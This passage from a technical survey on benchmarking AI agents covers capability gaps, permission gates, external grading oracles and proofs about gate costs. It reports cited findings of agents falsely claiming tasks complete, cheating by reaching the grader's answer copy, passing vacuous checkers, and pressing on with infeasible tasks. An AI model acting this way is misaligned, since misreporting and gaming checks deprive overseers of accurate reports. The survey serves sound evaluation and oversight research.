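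upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task on each run would fail five times in a row about 8% of the time. Tian and colleagues report a similar upper limit on the success rate, 43% for each of their tasks, using a two-sided Wilson interval, and describe their screen as coarse quality control.

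The pooled result supports a claim about the set of tasks, but we can infer little from it about any single task. Zero passes in 75 runs puts the average success rate across the fifteen tasks below about 4%. But if one task had a true rate of 45% and the other fourteen had zero, the average would be only 3%.

Screening many candidates makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 candidate tasks each have a leak that lets the agent succeed in a fifth of its runs without the capability. About 33 would pass a five-run screen (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and the agent would then solve six or seven of them in the fixed arm. Thirty runs per candidate would catch nearly all 100.

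The same arithmetic applies to successes. Five passes in five runs give a lower bound of 55% on the true success rate. Three passes in five, the minimum in Tian and colleagues' screen, are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 23% to 88%.

A task's design can provide much better evidence that it needs the missing capability than test runs can. If the answer includes a random six-digit number that the agent has no way to see, the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. Showing that by experiment would take about three million failed runs. Runs are still worth doing, but mainly to find workarounds the designer overlooked.

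### Leaks

The simplest way to succeed without the missing capability is to guess. Random guessing gets about 50% on yes-or-no questions, however well the designer hides the evidence. An agent's ordinary habits can also lead to the right answer. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether agents ask users for standing rules that later tool calls depend on. Without learning the rules, agents still got 14.3% to 78.6% of decisions right in the communication tasks and 30.3% to 63.6% in the workspace tasks, probably because of clues in the task and sensible defaults. A convention that most companies follow is therefore a poor choice of rule to withhold, since an agent may follow it without being told.

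An agent may also have seen the answer in training. Cheng and colleagues report that nine models completed between 223 and 678 of the 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. They checked 100 of these cases by hand and found that in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suggest that models may have memorised answers to public benchmarks. However, the counts probably include failures, because for every model the number of "completed" tasks equals the number on which it failed to stop, yet the paper also reports token use for runs that carried on and then failed. The extent of memorisation is therefore unclear.

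A general-purpose tool can also do the work of one that the designer removed. *Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) reports that, in one agent's inventory of its own tools, a command shell still covered 5 of 10 kinds of effect after the tools named for them were removed.

Invented data prevents both guessing and memorisation. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) contains 323 tasks built around databases that a language model filled with fictional users, songs and meetings. A task-writing model could query the whole database and run code, while the agent under test gets only ordinary product functions, such as searching for a song or booking a room. Zheng and colleagues use "information gap" for the difference in what the two can see and "tool gap" for the difference in what they can do.

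They protect the information gap by rewording each request to give a rule for identifying the targets without naming them, as in "add the unavailable songs in my favorites". The agent has to look up which songs those are. It can do this with its starting tools, so this is not a capability gap in the sense used here, but the same rewording keeps a withheld file's contents out of a prompt.

The tool gap is a useful warning because it makes tasks harder without making them impossible. Across 11 models, code execution raised the average success rate from 54.6% to 63.9%, by the published scores, and cut the number of tool calls per task from about 60 to 16. These tasks measure how much a tool helps, but they would be nearly useless for measuring acquisition dependence, since an agent that never gained the tool would still solve more than half of them.

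### A task that needs a file

A setup script can turn the ledger example into a strict capability-gap task. At the start of each run, the script gives every entry in the supplier's ledger a random six-digit reference number and leaves a few of those entries out of the company's ledger. The agent must return the reference numbers of the omitted entries, which are recorded only in the folder it can't yet open.

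The designer then searches everything the agent can read for the reference numbers, including logs, backups, file names and cached previews. The grader needs its own copy, which the agent must also be unable to read. Each repetition should use new numbers so that an answer from an earlier run is no longer correct. Within a repetition, all four arms should use the same numbers so that the comparison stays paired.

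Two further checks come from the studies above. The agent should succeed in nearly every run when the folder is attached, and its answer should no longer match the original one when the folder holds a different but equally plausible ledger. The operator's policy must also allow access to the folder for this job, or the agent would have no legitimate way to succeed in the gated arm.

### A task that needs a tool

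When the missing capability is a tool, the safest choice is to ask for a fact that is available only from a running service. Suppose the agent must report which of 40 disputed payments a simulated bank has settled. The bank decides each one at random at the start of the run and reveals the results only through a status tool, which the agent lacks. A guess has a 1 in 2⁴⁰ chance of being right, or about one in a trillion, whereas with a single payment it would pass half the time. The sandbox also has to block direct connections to the simulated bank, since an agent with network access might otherwise query it without the tool.

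Requiring a difficult computation creates a weaker gap, because the agent may not need the missing program. GPT-5.5 answered 121 of Zhang and colleagues' questions correctly by reasoning alone, and an agent that can run code may be able to write its own version of the program. The gap becomes strict if the computation uses something hidden from the agent. For example, the task could require the reconciliation to be digitally signed with a key that never leaves the signing service.

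Tasks built on hidden facts can't show whether the agent can build what it lacks, though, because no program it writes will reveal what the bank has settled. To test that, the designer needs work that a program could do but that exceeds the agent's limits when done by hand, such as extracting totals from 5,000 invoices within 50 tool calls. The agent must start with no way to run code, and the open arm must let it gain one. Whether the agent needs that capability then depends on the call limit, so the benchmark should report the limit as part of the task.

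### A task that needs a sub-agent

Sub-agents are the hardest capability to make strictly necessary, because a parent with the same access and enough time can usually do their work itself, one piece after another. The designer has to obstruct a single agent, and there are three obvious ways to do that.

| Device | What should stop a single agent | How it may manage anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Too much text for one context window | It can't hold all the material at once | It reads in portions and keeps notes, or processes the text with a script |
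| Separate credentials | It can't open something that the sub-agent can | Someone gives it the credential directly |
| A deadline | It can't finish the pieces one after another in time | It makes several tool calls at once |

The first device is the weakest because a single agent can summarise each document into a file and then work from the summaries. This workaround fails on tasks that need many details from all the documents together, but those are often the tasks that a short script handles best. Context windows have also grown with new models, so an unchanged task may lose its capability gap.

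Separate credentials create a strict gap, but it may be the wrong one. If only a sub-agent in the purchasing department can read the supplier's ledger, the parent lacks only access to a file, and attaching the ledger would solve the task without any sub-agent. A rule that no single agent may hold both permissions fixes this. For example, one agent must prepare a payment and another must approve it, as companies often require of their staff.

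An experiment in *Deny Without Disabling* shows why a benchmark should treat the number of agents and the distribution of information separately. It varied the two independently while a reviewing component tried to recognise a protected record from the agents' messages. Adding agents that held no part of the record did not affect recognition. When the record was split among the largest number of agents, the reviewer missed it in 19 of 168 cases, even though all the pieces were still present. A task with separate credentials changes what each agent holds, so its results shouldn't count as evidence about the value of additional workers.

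A deadline comes closest to testing that value. Suppose 12 suppliers' systems each take five minutes to answer and the agent has 15 minutes. Querying them one at a time takes an hour, while four workers can finish in 15 minutes. But many harnesses, including E-Bench's, let one agent make several calls at once, so a single agent can query all 12 together. The harness therefore has to limit each agent to one call at a time in every arm. A simulated clock is also better than a real one, because server load could otherwise affect whether the agent passes.

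Which gap to build depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Credentials with a separation-of-duties rule create the gap that is hardest to work around, and they suit a study of gates. A deadline on a simulated clock suits a study of parallel work. Evaluators can use long documents to measure how much a sub-agent helps, but the fixed arm will probably score well above zero.

### Matched tasks in which refusal is correct

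A benchmark with only gap tasks rewards an agent that requests everything and a gate that approves everything, so it also needs tasks where the right outcome is a refusal. These tasks should closely match the gap tasks in style and subject, so that neither the agent nor the gate can use those features to tell them apart.

*Deny Without Disabling* offers a design for this, called authorization-paired evaluation. Each pair contains a prohibited use and an authorized use that the task requires, within the same scenario. D is 1 if the prohibited use goes through and 0 if it doesn't. A is 1 if the authorized use is completed and 0 if it isn't. The score for the pair is

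C = (1 − D) × A

so a pair counts only if both halves come out right. A gate that approves everything has A = 1 and D = 1 and scores zero. A gate that refuses everything has A = 0 and D = 0 and also scores zero. If the set contained only prohibited uses, the second gate would look perfect.

The evaluator has to compute C for each pair before averaging. Suppose a hypothetical gate stops 80% of prohibited uses and lets 80% of authorized ones succeed. It could get both halves right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs, depending on how often its errors fall on the same pairs.

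There are two ways to build a pair. The first runs the same task twice under opposite permissions. In one run, the operator's policy allows the ledger agent to read the supplier's folder, and in the other, a legal dispute has put it off limits. This tests whether the outcome changes when the policy does. The second puts two similar objects with opposite permissions into one run, such as two suppliers' folders, only one of which the agent may open. This tests whether the gate can tell them apart. In an experiment of the second kind, a reviewer that recognised only the type of sensitive content usually withheld the forbidden value but never got a whole pair right, because it failed to let the permitted value through.

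The two halves of a pair must differ in information the gate receives. A gate that follows fixed rules will make the same decision in both runs if it receives identical information, so it can't get both right. The designer should put the difference in the policy the gate reads and leave the user's request unchanged.

In a third version of the task, the capability doesn't exist. The supplier may never have sent a ledger, for instance, so the agent should look for it, find nothing and say so. Agents are often bad at this. Cheng and colleagues told models to judge whether each task was feasible before starting and to stop if it wasn't. The best model still carried on with 23.5% of the infeasible tasks on average, and the worst with 73.9%. A model that stopped every time would score perfectly on those tasks, so they too need a solvable counterpart.

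Refusal tasks need a separate score. An agent in the fixed arm can't obtain the forbidden folder, so it passes these tasks as long as it reports honestly that it couldn't finish. In the invented example of 100 gap tasks, the fixed arm solved 4 and the gated arm 58. If the evaluator adds 100 refusal tasks and both arms handle them all correctly, the combined scores are 52% and 79%. Acquisition dependence then appears to drop from 54 points to 27, although neither the agent nor the gate has changed.

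## Grading by an external oracle

Most agent systems have their own verifier, which determines whether the system treats a task as done. It may be a test suite the agent runs, a second model that reviews the result, or just the agent's own statement that it has finished. To grade whether the agent completed the task, a benchmark needs a separate check, an external oracle, that the agent's system does not run or read and cannot change.

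An agent's own verifier usually has the same information as the agent. If the ledger agent can't open the supplier's folder, a reviewer in the same sandbox can't either, so the reviewer can only judge whether the reconciliation looks plausible. The verifier's error rates may also differ between arms.

The gate and the grader may even rely on the same component. Suppose one language model both reviews requests for access and grades finished work. If it wrongly classifies the supplier's ledger as unnecessary for the job, it will refuse the request and then accept a report written without the ledger. On that task, the gate would appear not to reduce the agent's success.

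### How a verifier's errors change the scores

Let p be the share of tasks the agent really solves. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of correct work that the verifier accepts, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of incorrect work that it accepts. Then

accepted share = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct work and 30% of incorrect work (invented rates). Applied to the earlier example of 100 tasks, it gives these scores:

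| Arm | True success | Accepted by the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 4% | 32.6% |
| Gated | 58% | 67.7% |
| Open | 70% | 75.5% |
| Supplied | 82% | 83.3% |

If the verifier's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) are the same in every arm, each difference between arms is multiplied by TPR − FPR, here 0.65. The measured governance cost falls from 12 points to 7.8, and acquisition dependence from 54 to 35.1. The fixed arm's score changes most because nearly all its work is wrong. If the tasks have true gaps, the verifier accepts a share of the fixed arm's work close to its FPR in that arm.

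The errors also add noise. With a perfect grader, about 101 tasks were enough to detect the 12-point difference. With this verifier, the experiment would need about 370, assuming its errors are independent between the two arms.

An evaluator who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (accepted share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

But finding the rates requires an outside check on a sample of the work, and the sample has to cover each arm separately. The next table shows why. It keeps everything from the example except the FPR in the gated arm:

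| FPR in the gated arm | Gated score | Apparent governance cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.3% | 16.2 points |
| 30% | 67.7% | 7.8 points |
| 45% | 74.0% | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 80.3% | −4.8 points |

Above about 49%, the gate appears to improve the agent, although it really prevents 12 successes in every 100 tasks.

Whether the FPR will rise or fall is hard to predict. A refused agent may write a polished report from the ledger it has, which a verifier without the other ledger will often accept. Or it may say that it could not get the file, which makes the failure easy to recognise.

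### What agents report about their own progress

The simplest internal signal is the agent's report that it has finished. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how a missing tool affects that report. They scripted conversations in which the agent had completed one step of a task but not the next. In one version, they withdrew the tool for the remaining step and told the agent that another system would handle it. This raised the share of responses that falsely reported the task complete from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models.

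Some of those responses may have meant only that this agent had nothing left to do. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a follow-up on eight models, varying separately whether the tool was missing and who was assigned responsibility. Removing the tool increased false reports of completion for every model and in all three wordings they tried.

An agent that a gate has refused is in much the same position as the one that lost its tool. If the FPR were 6.2% in the open arm and 64.4% in the gated arm, with TPR still at 95%, true scores of 70% and 58% would read as 68.4% and 82.1%, and the gate would appear to add 14 points. The scripted conversations contained no gate, so this example only illustrates how badly self-reports could mislead in this comparison.

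Agents also fail to report work they have completed. Wang and colleagues asked models to state their progress during telecom tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's policies. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 correctly reported completed tasks 87% to 89% of the time, but the newer GPT-6 Astra did so only 48% of the time. When it was wrong, it usually named an earlier stage, although its reports in the middle of a task were always correct.

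### Measuring a separate verifier

A second model that reviews the work is likely to be more reliable than the agent's own word, but someone still has to measure how reliable. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, define a verifier's strength as the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and those of a trusted reference. TP and TN are the numbers of work items it correctly accepts and correctly rejects, and FP and FN are the numbers it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects:

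strength = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Perfect agreement gives 1. A verifier that always returns the same verdict counts as 0, although its accuracy can be high if most of the work deserves that verdict.

A language-model judge graded 80 runs of τ²-bench airline tasks, with the benchmark's own program check as the reference. The judge accepted 30 of the 38 successful runs (79%) and 4 of the 42 failures (about 10%), and its agreement with the reference was 0.70 by Cohen's kappa. Grading with this judge would multiply a difference in success rates by the gap between those two percentages, so a 12-point drop caused by governance would be measured as 8.3 points.

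Another verifier compared the agent's actions with a reference list. Its strength, 0.67, was almost the same as the judge's, but it wrongly accepted 21% of failures and wrongly rejected 12% of successes, whereas the judge wrongly rejected 21% of successes. An evaluator who wants to correct the scores therefore needs both error rates, because this difference isn't visible from strength alone.

The judge's error rates are also uncertain, because all four wrong acceptances came from repeated runs of one task and all eight wrong rejections came from runs of two. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval of 0.36 to 1 for the judge's strength. Wang and Qi calculate that showing an FPR of 5% or less would take about 59 separate failed tasks with no wrong acceptances.

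A verifier can also stop checking without any visible error. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scores the diversity of training data from 0 to 1, and the platform doesn't train on data that scores too low. The prompt instructs the model to penalise data dominated by a few source tasks. In the deployed setting, the model returned exactly 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common source supplied a third of the examples or 83% of them. The score did not change when the researchers removed every mention of this imbalance from the prompt.

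Such a collapse occurred in 9 of 37 configurations, all with the smallest of three judge models. When all three models received identical inputs, both larger ones responded to the imbalance. So a judge that works in one configuration can be useless in another. The platform had accepted the judge that collapsed because it always returned a score.

Wang and Qi propose two tests that take little effort. The first removes the property the verifier should judge and checks whether the score changes. For the reconciliation, an evaluator would delete the list of unmatched entries from a good report and submit the rest. The second checks that each setting the verifier relies on takes effect. Three of their settings did not, and in one case a company gateway dropped the required output format without reporting an error.

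### Runs that end before the agent stops

Whether a run ended normally is another poor substitute for correctness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) ran coding agents for up to 1,200 seconds per task. When an agent reached the limit, the system cancelled it, and an external grader tested the agent's code changes. Across six combinations of model and harness, 81 graded runs hit the limit, and 22 of them had already produced a passing patch.

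Two of those combinations used Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 tasks, with two runs planned per task, so that only the harness was meant to differ:

| Result, out of 160 planned runs | Anthropic's harness | deepagents, a neutral harness |
|---|---|---|
| Run ended normally | 150 (94%) | 126 (79%) |
| Patch passed the hidden tests | 78 (49%) | 80 (50%) |
| Patch passed within the time limit, without cancellation | 78 (49%) | 69 (43%) |

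An evaluator who counted every run that ended normally as a success would have reported a 15-point advantage for Anthropic's harness. The hidden tests showed no clear difference. Counting every cancelled run as a failure would have put Anthropic's harness almost 6 points ahead, instead of 1 point behind.

A gate could cause the same imbalance, because requests and refusals use up time. The evaluator should report both whether the output was correct when the run stopped and whether the agent finished by itself. The second result doesn't measure correctness, but it matters in practice because a company might not be able to use a correct patch if nobody knew it was complete.

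The system's own verifier should stay in place in every arm, because it helps determine when the agent stops and so affects true success. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a harness ended the session whenever the agent omitted a required progress report, which ended 22.7% of runs. Removing such a component for the benchmark would mean testing a different agent. Recording the verifier's verdicts alongside the oracle's also shows how often each arm ends with the system wrongly treating the work as done.

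### Forms of oracle

External oracles come in four main forms, and each has something that the agent must not be able to reach:

| Form | What it examines | What it must keep from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state check | The database or files after the run | The required final state |
| Hidden tests | The behaviour of the submitted program | The tests and a reference solution |
| Exact value | One answer or list of answers | The grader's copy of the answer |
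| Rubric with a judge | A text or other open-ended work | The answer key and any channel to the judge except the submission |

In all four cases, the agent must also be unable to change the checker. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) define this requirement precisely in *Bounded Loops*. They call the checker a "gate", though it judges finished work and does not control permissions. The worker and the checker must be separate objects, the worker cannot have write access to the checker's code, and the checker must not read the worker's transcript. The checker also does not modify the work.

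A proof shows that, under these conditions, no run can end as done without a recorded pass from the checker. The ban on transcripts also keeps the agent's account of its work from influencing the verdict. A common alternative, a validation step in the same code repository as the work, doesn't meet the definition if one change can alter both the work and the test.

A benchmark needs more separation than this, because the definition doesn't stop the worker from reading the checker, and the same harness runs both. An agent that could read the checker for the ledger task could copy the reference numbers from it. The oracle should run after the agent has stopped, somewhere the agent never had access to, on a copy of the output that the agent can't change.

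Arjmandi's study used hidden tests to grade each agent's patch. Each agent worked in its own virtual machine on a copy of the repository that never contained the tests or the reference solution. The system extracted the patch from outside the machine and later graded it in a separate container.

A final-state check can reveal failures that don't show in the transcript. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of a GPT-4o mini agent's failures on τ²-bench airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any tool reporting an error. For example, the agent might cancel a booking that the policy protects, and the tool would accept the call.

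The check must not rely on the agent's own report of the outcome. If the ledger agent can write "balanced" in a status field, reading that field is no better than asking the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a self-attested check. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, accepts an automatic check only if it reads fields that the agent can't write. The check's result must also change when those fields change, and stay the same when only the record's wording changes.

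Exact answers are the easiest to grade, but the grader has to recognise them. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra put its progress reports in a JSON wrapper, which their strict parser rejected, so the model scored 0% at every stage. After they removed the wrapper, it scored 99.6% before acting, 100% in the middle of tasks and 48.1% after completion. The prompt should specify the format if it matters; otherwise, the grader should accept any clear version of the answer.

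Some work, such as an explanation of why the supplier's ledger has an extra entry, needs a judge to grade it. The designer should first split the rubric into separate conditions, because fixed checks can settle many of them. For example, a rule might require a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgment, but a fixed check can compare two timestamps to determine whether the firm met the deadline.

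Models are unreliable at sorting conditions in this way. Rhodes had four models classify 832 of them. On clear cases, their agreement (κ) was between 0.92 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On regulatory text, it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. On a set of rules for AI agents, GPT-4o wrongly classified 71% of the conditions that need judgment as ones a fixed check could settle. The correct labels for the real rules came partly from a language model, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But a benchmark has few enough tasks that a person can sort the conditions before anyone runs an agent.

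Agreement with a second model doesn't show that the judge is reliable. Rhodes found that higher agreement with a reference judge did not mean that a larger share of the conditions was checkable, because the judge can share the other models' blind spots.

Bhardwaj and colleagues require work to pass both a fixed check and a judge. The judge can therefore reject good work, but it can't approve work that fails the fixed check. An agent that persuaded the judge to approve its explanation would still fail if its list of reference numbers was wrong.

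### Errors in the oracle

Separation protects the oracle from the agent, but it doesn't make the oracle accurate. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a mistake in one of their own tasks, which asked an agent to repair a ledger that didn't reconcile. The checker required total debits to equal total credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both requirements, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt forbade this, but nothing enforced the rule. The corrected checker fails the agent if any of the original transaction identifiers are missing.

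They found 47 checkers with this kind of flaw, which they call vacuity, in a catalogue that had already passed review and shipped. Vacuity would be especially harmful in a capability-gap benchmark. If the oracle for the reconciliation task checked only that each entry on the agent's list appears in just one ledger, an agent without the supplier's file could pass by handing in an empty list. Such false passes would occur mostly in the fixed arm and among refused runs in the gated arm, making both acquisition dependence and governance cost look too small.

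Bhardwaj and colleagues measure how often checkers accept bad work by deliberately damaging good work and testing whether the checkers reject it. After they repaired the checkers, none of 209 damaged results passed, but they had used the same collection of damaged work to guide the repairs. When they damaged the work in new ways and left the checkers unchanged, 23.3% of the results passed. An oracle's designer should therefore hold back some wrong answers, preferably written by someone else, until the oracle is finished.

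Oracles also reject correct work. In Arjmandi's suite, the hidden tests for roughly 30 of the 179 repository tasks refer to internal parts of the code by exact name, so a correct solution that uses other names fails. The study didn't keep a record of which tasks these were, so nobody can tell whether the problem favoured one harness.

Tests that reject correct work could easily favour one arm of a gate experiment, because an agent that builds its own tools may reach the right result in a way the designer didn't expect. Suppose the oracle never accepts incorrect work, but rejects 10% of correct work in the gated arm and 20% in the open arm, where agents improvise more. True scores of 58% in the gated arm and 70% in the open arm would then be measured as 52.2% and 56%, and the difference would shrink from 12 points to 3.8. The oracle should check results or behaviour, whatever method the agent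 used, and a separate measure should record whether that method broke the policy.

Before scoring any agent, Arjmandi checked that the reference solution passed, the unchanged code failed, and repeated grading gave the same verdict. These checks caught one defective reference solution. They would not have caught the naming problem, because a reference solution already uses the names used in the tests. To catch that problem, the designer needs a second correct solution whose author has not seen the tests.

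The grading system can also break down. Arjmandi's first full pass produced 85 grader errors because a disk was full, and regrading 114 suspect runs removed all the errors. Wang and Qi report a less visible problem. Runs that had failed because of infrastructure errors stayed in the results with an empty transcript and no score, and the benchmark software gave no warning. An evaluator who read the missing scores as zeros would wrongly count these runs as the agent's failures.

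*Bounded Loops* adds a third verdict, "incapacity", to pass and reject. The checker may return "incapacity" only if it was called incorrectly or one of its own files is missing or unreadable. If the agent's file is missing, empty or unreadable, the checker rejects it. Otherwise, an agent could get another attempt instead of a failure by submitting nothing.

Finally, the evaluator should hand-check a sample of both accepted and rejected work from each arm. The fixed arm's few passes are a good place to start because they are already suspect.

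### Scoring a run that cheats

An agent may satisfy the oracle without doing the task, for example by finding the grader's copy of the reference numbers. By contrast, an agent that takes the supplier's ledger from a colleague's mailbox breaks the policy but still carries out the reconciliation.

The rule for scoring such runs can change the result considerably. Suppose that 6 of the 70 passes in the open arm and 1 of the 58 in the gated arm came from the grader's copy (invented numbers):

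| Scoring rule | Gated | Open | Governance cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the runs as successes | 58.0% | 70.0% | 12.0 points |
| Count them as failures | 57.0% | 64.0% | 7.0 points |
| Leave them out | 57.6% | 68.1% | 10.5 points |

Runs in which the agent cheated by reaching the grader are best counted as failures by default, because the agent has not shown that it can do the work. Leaving them out breaks the pairing, since the same task may remain in the other arm. The open arm is likely to have more of these runs, because an agent that can acquire anything has more chances to reach the grader. The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the results and also report the scores under the alternatives. If cheating is common, closing the leak and rerunning all the arms is better.

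### Refused calls in a replay

Some graders repeat the recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the environment and inspect the result, rather than the state the agent left behind. In τ²-bench, this can go wrong when a gate has refused a call.

Suppose an airline agent tries to cancel a booking that can't be cancelled under the policy. The gate blocks the call, and the agent correctly tells the customer that it can't cancel the booking. But the blocked call is still in the record, and the grader repeats it in a fresh environment that has no gate. There the call cancels the booking, so the successful run is graded as a failure.

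Reddy and colleagues avoid this by removing refused calls from the record before the grader repeats it. The correction affects only runs with a gate, because runs without one have no refused calls. In their main experiment, where the gates raised the agent's success, 83 of the 250 gated runs contained at least one refusal, so the replay error could have affected up to a third of them. In the 100-task example, if the error caused the grader to mark 10 of the gated arm's 58 successes as failures, the governance cost would appear to be 22 points instead of 12.

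Acquisition makes the correction harder. An agent may repeat a refused call after getting approval, as in ToolFence, so the grader must remove only the attempt that never ran. It must also add each tool and permission to the fresh environment at the point in the replay where the agent gained it. Otherwise the replay will reject calls that worked in the real run, and the gated and open arms will lose successes that the supplied arm keeps. If the harness can save the environment at the end of the run, the oracle can inspect that saved state and skip the replay.

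## Mathematical results on what a gate must cost

Several recent papers prove results about the part of a gate's cost that no designer could avoid. None of them analyses a capability-gap benchmark, and each assumes something that may not hold for a real agent, so they are useful to an evaluator mainly as a source of ideas about what to measure.

### Sound and transparent gates

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, models a gate as a rule applied to each proposed action before it takes effect. The gate has a record of the actions that have already taken effect. It can allow the new action, block it or replace it with another. A policy specifies which sequences of actions are acceptable. Ray then defines three terms:

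- A gate is sound if, whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never break the policy.
- A gate is transparent if it never blocks or changes anything as long as all the agent's proposals comply with the policy.
- A gate's utility loss is the probability that it blocks or changes an action, given that the action complies.

Utility loss is a rate of false denials per action, like Tallam's false-deny rate. A gate can easily achieve soundness alone by refusing everything, or transparency alone by allowing everything.

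Ray proves that a gate can be both sound and transparent exactly when every violation happens at a definite moment and the gate can determine without error whether the next action would be that moment. A daily cap on payments qualifies, because the gate can keep a running total and refuse the payment that would exceed the cap. A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation doesn't qualify. It is never too late for the confirmation, so the rule is never definitely broken, and the gate has to allow or refuse the payment with no information about what will follow. The rule does qualify if it sets a deadline, such as at most ten other actions between payment and confirmation, because the gate can then refuse the eleventh.

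A gate can check exactly whether the ledger agent reads only the folders on a list, and L3M's tokens implement this kind of rule. A gate can't check exactly whether the agent reads only the folders its job requires, because someone has to judge what the job requires. ToolFence's reviewer makes this kind of judgment.

If a benchmark's policy is exactly checkable, a gate can avoid all false denials, so any in the logs indicate a faulty gate or missing information. Correct refusals and stalls may still keep the governance cost above zero. Ray's theorem doesn't cover delays, retries or the effect of a refusal on the agent's next move.

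The theorem also assumes that the gate has a record of every relevant action. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither could alone. Suppose one agent may read the supplier's bank details and another may make payments, but the policy forbids combining the two. A gate that checks each agent separately must either refuse a harmless grant or risk the forbidden combination. Zhu and Wang's broker avoids this by checking everything under one controller together. A benchmark can test for the problem with pairs of capabilities that the policy permits separately but not together.

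### When the gate relies on a fallible judge

When a policy requires judgment, the gate typically has a model score each action and blocks those above a threshold. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to find the lowest possible false-denial rate for each miss rate, the share of violations that get through. No threshold, ensemble or wrapper can do better with the same information.

An invented example gives an idea of the size of this loss. Suppose the scores of compliant and violating actions follow two bell curves of equal width, with averages d standard deviations apart. The lowest possible false-denial rate is then

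1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(miss rate) + d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Miss rate | False denials, weaker judge (d = 1) | False denials, stronger judge (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 24% |
| 5% | 74% | 36% |
| 1% | 91% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Even the stronger judge refuses over a third of legitimate actions to stop 95% of violations. A gate that stops every violation has to refuse every action here, because a violation could get any score that a legitimate action gets.

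Long tasks require a lower miss rate. Suppose a task contains ten violating proposals and the operator will tolerate one or more getting through in at most 5% of runs. If the judge's errors are independent, the miss rate m must satisfy 1 − (1 − m)¹⁰ ≤ 0.05, so m can be at most about 0.5%. At that miss rate, the stronger judge would refuse about 71% of compliant actions.

An evaluator should therefore compare gates at the same miss rate, since a lower governance cost may only reflect a looser threshold. A gate already on the best possible curve can improve only with better information. For example, the operator could give the reviewer a list of the folders approved for each job.

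Ray also shows how to certify a miss rate without assuming bell curves. The operator uses a method called conformal risk control to choose the threshold from a sample of known violations. The guarantee holds on average, provided later violations resemble those in the sample. But a gate that refuses everything can also be certified.

With a small sample, a gate may have to block everything to certify a low miss rate. The standard method adds one imaginary miss, so n known violations can't certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). Certifying 0.5% per action takes at least 199 violations, even if the judge catches them all. Ray calibrated on half of 35 violations, which was too few to certify a 5% target, and the resulting threshold blocked everything for all 23 judges. A certificate is informative only alongside the false-denial rate.

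### Why recorded runs cannot reveal the cost

The trade-off between misses and false denials assumes that a refusal doesn't change what the agent proposes next. Ray constructs two systems to show what happens when it does. In both, the first proposal is a violation with probability q (say one half), and the judge gives every action the same score. If the gate allows the first proposal, the second is always harmless. If the gate blocks it, system A proposes something harmless, while system B proposes a new violation with probability p (again one half).

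Without a gate, the two systems behave identically. A gate that must prevent every violation has to block the first proposal in both. It can then allow system A's second proposal but must block system B's. On average, it blocks 0.5 compliant actions per run in system A and 1 in system B.

No analysis of ungated runs and judge scores could detect this difference, so an evaluator can't calculate the governance cost by passing the recorded actions from those runs through the gate. The evaluator has to run the agent again behind the gate.

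Ray's method can calculate the best possible gate if the agent's reactions are known. In a small, fully specified model with two steps and a 5% limit on risk, the cost was 0.551 for the best gate that remembered earlier steps, 0.863 for a gate that used only the current score and step, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. Giving a gate the history of a run may prevent many needless refusals, but nobody has such a complete model of a working agent.

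### Risk over a long series of changes

An agent that keeps the tools it acquires changes itself repeatedly, so small risks can add up. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a gate can accept useful changes indefinitely while keeping the total risk bounded. Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts the nth proposed change if it is unsafe, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts the change if it is safe. The gate should satisfy both

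δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + … < ∞ and TPR₁ + TPR₂ + TPR₃ + … = ∞.

The condition on δₙ keeps the expected number of unsafe acceptances finite, and the condition on TPRₙ rules out a gate that effectively stops accepting anything after a while.

Scrivens proves that a classifier, a gate that labels each change from a few of its features, can't satisfy both conditions if safe and unsafe changes overlap in those features and δₙ falls like a power of n, such as 1/n². The proof bounds TPRₙ by a constant times δₙ^β, with β below 1. For these schedules, β can be set close enough to 1 that the bounds on TPRₙ also have a finite sum.

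Take δₙ = 0.1/n² and the weaker judge from the earlier example:

| Change | Chance of accepting it if unsafe | Chance of accepting it if safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 38.9% |
| 2nd | 2.5% | 16.9% |
| 3rd | 1.1% | 9.9% |
| 10th | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 100th | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Sum over all changes | 0.16 | about 1.2 |

Even if every proposal were safe, this gate would accept only about 1.2 changes on average, however long it ran. Holding the false acceptance rate at 10% would let it keep accepting 39% of safe changes indefinitely, but the number of unsafe changes it accepted would grow without limit.

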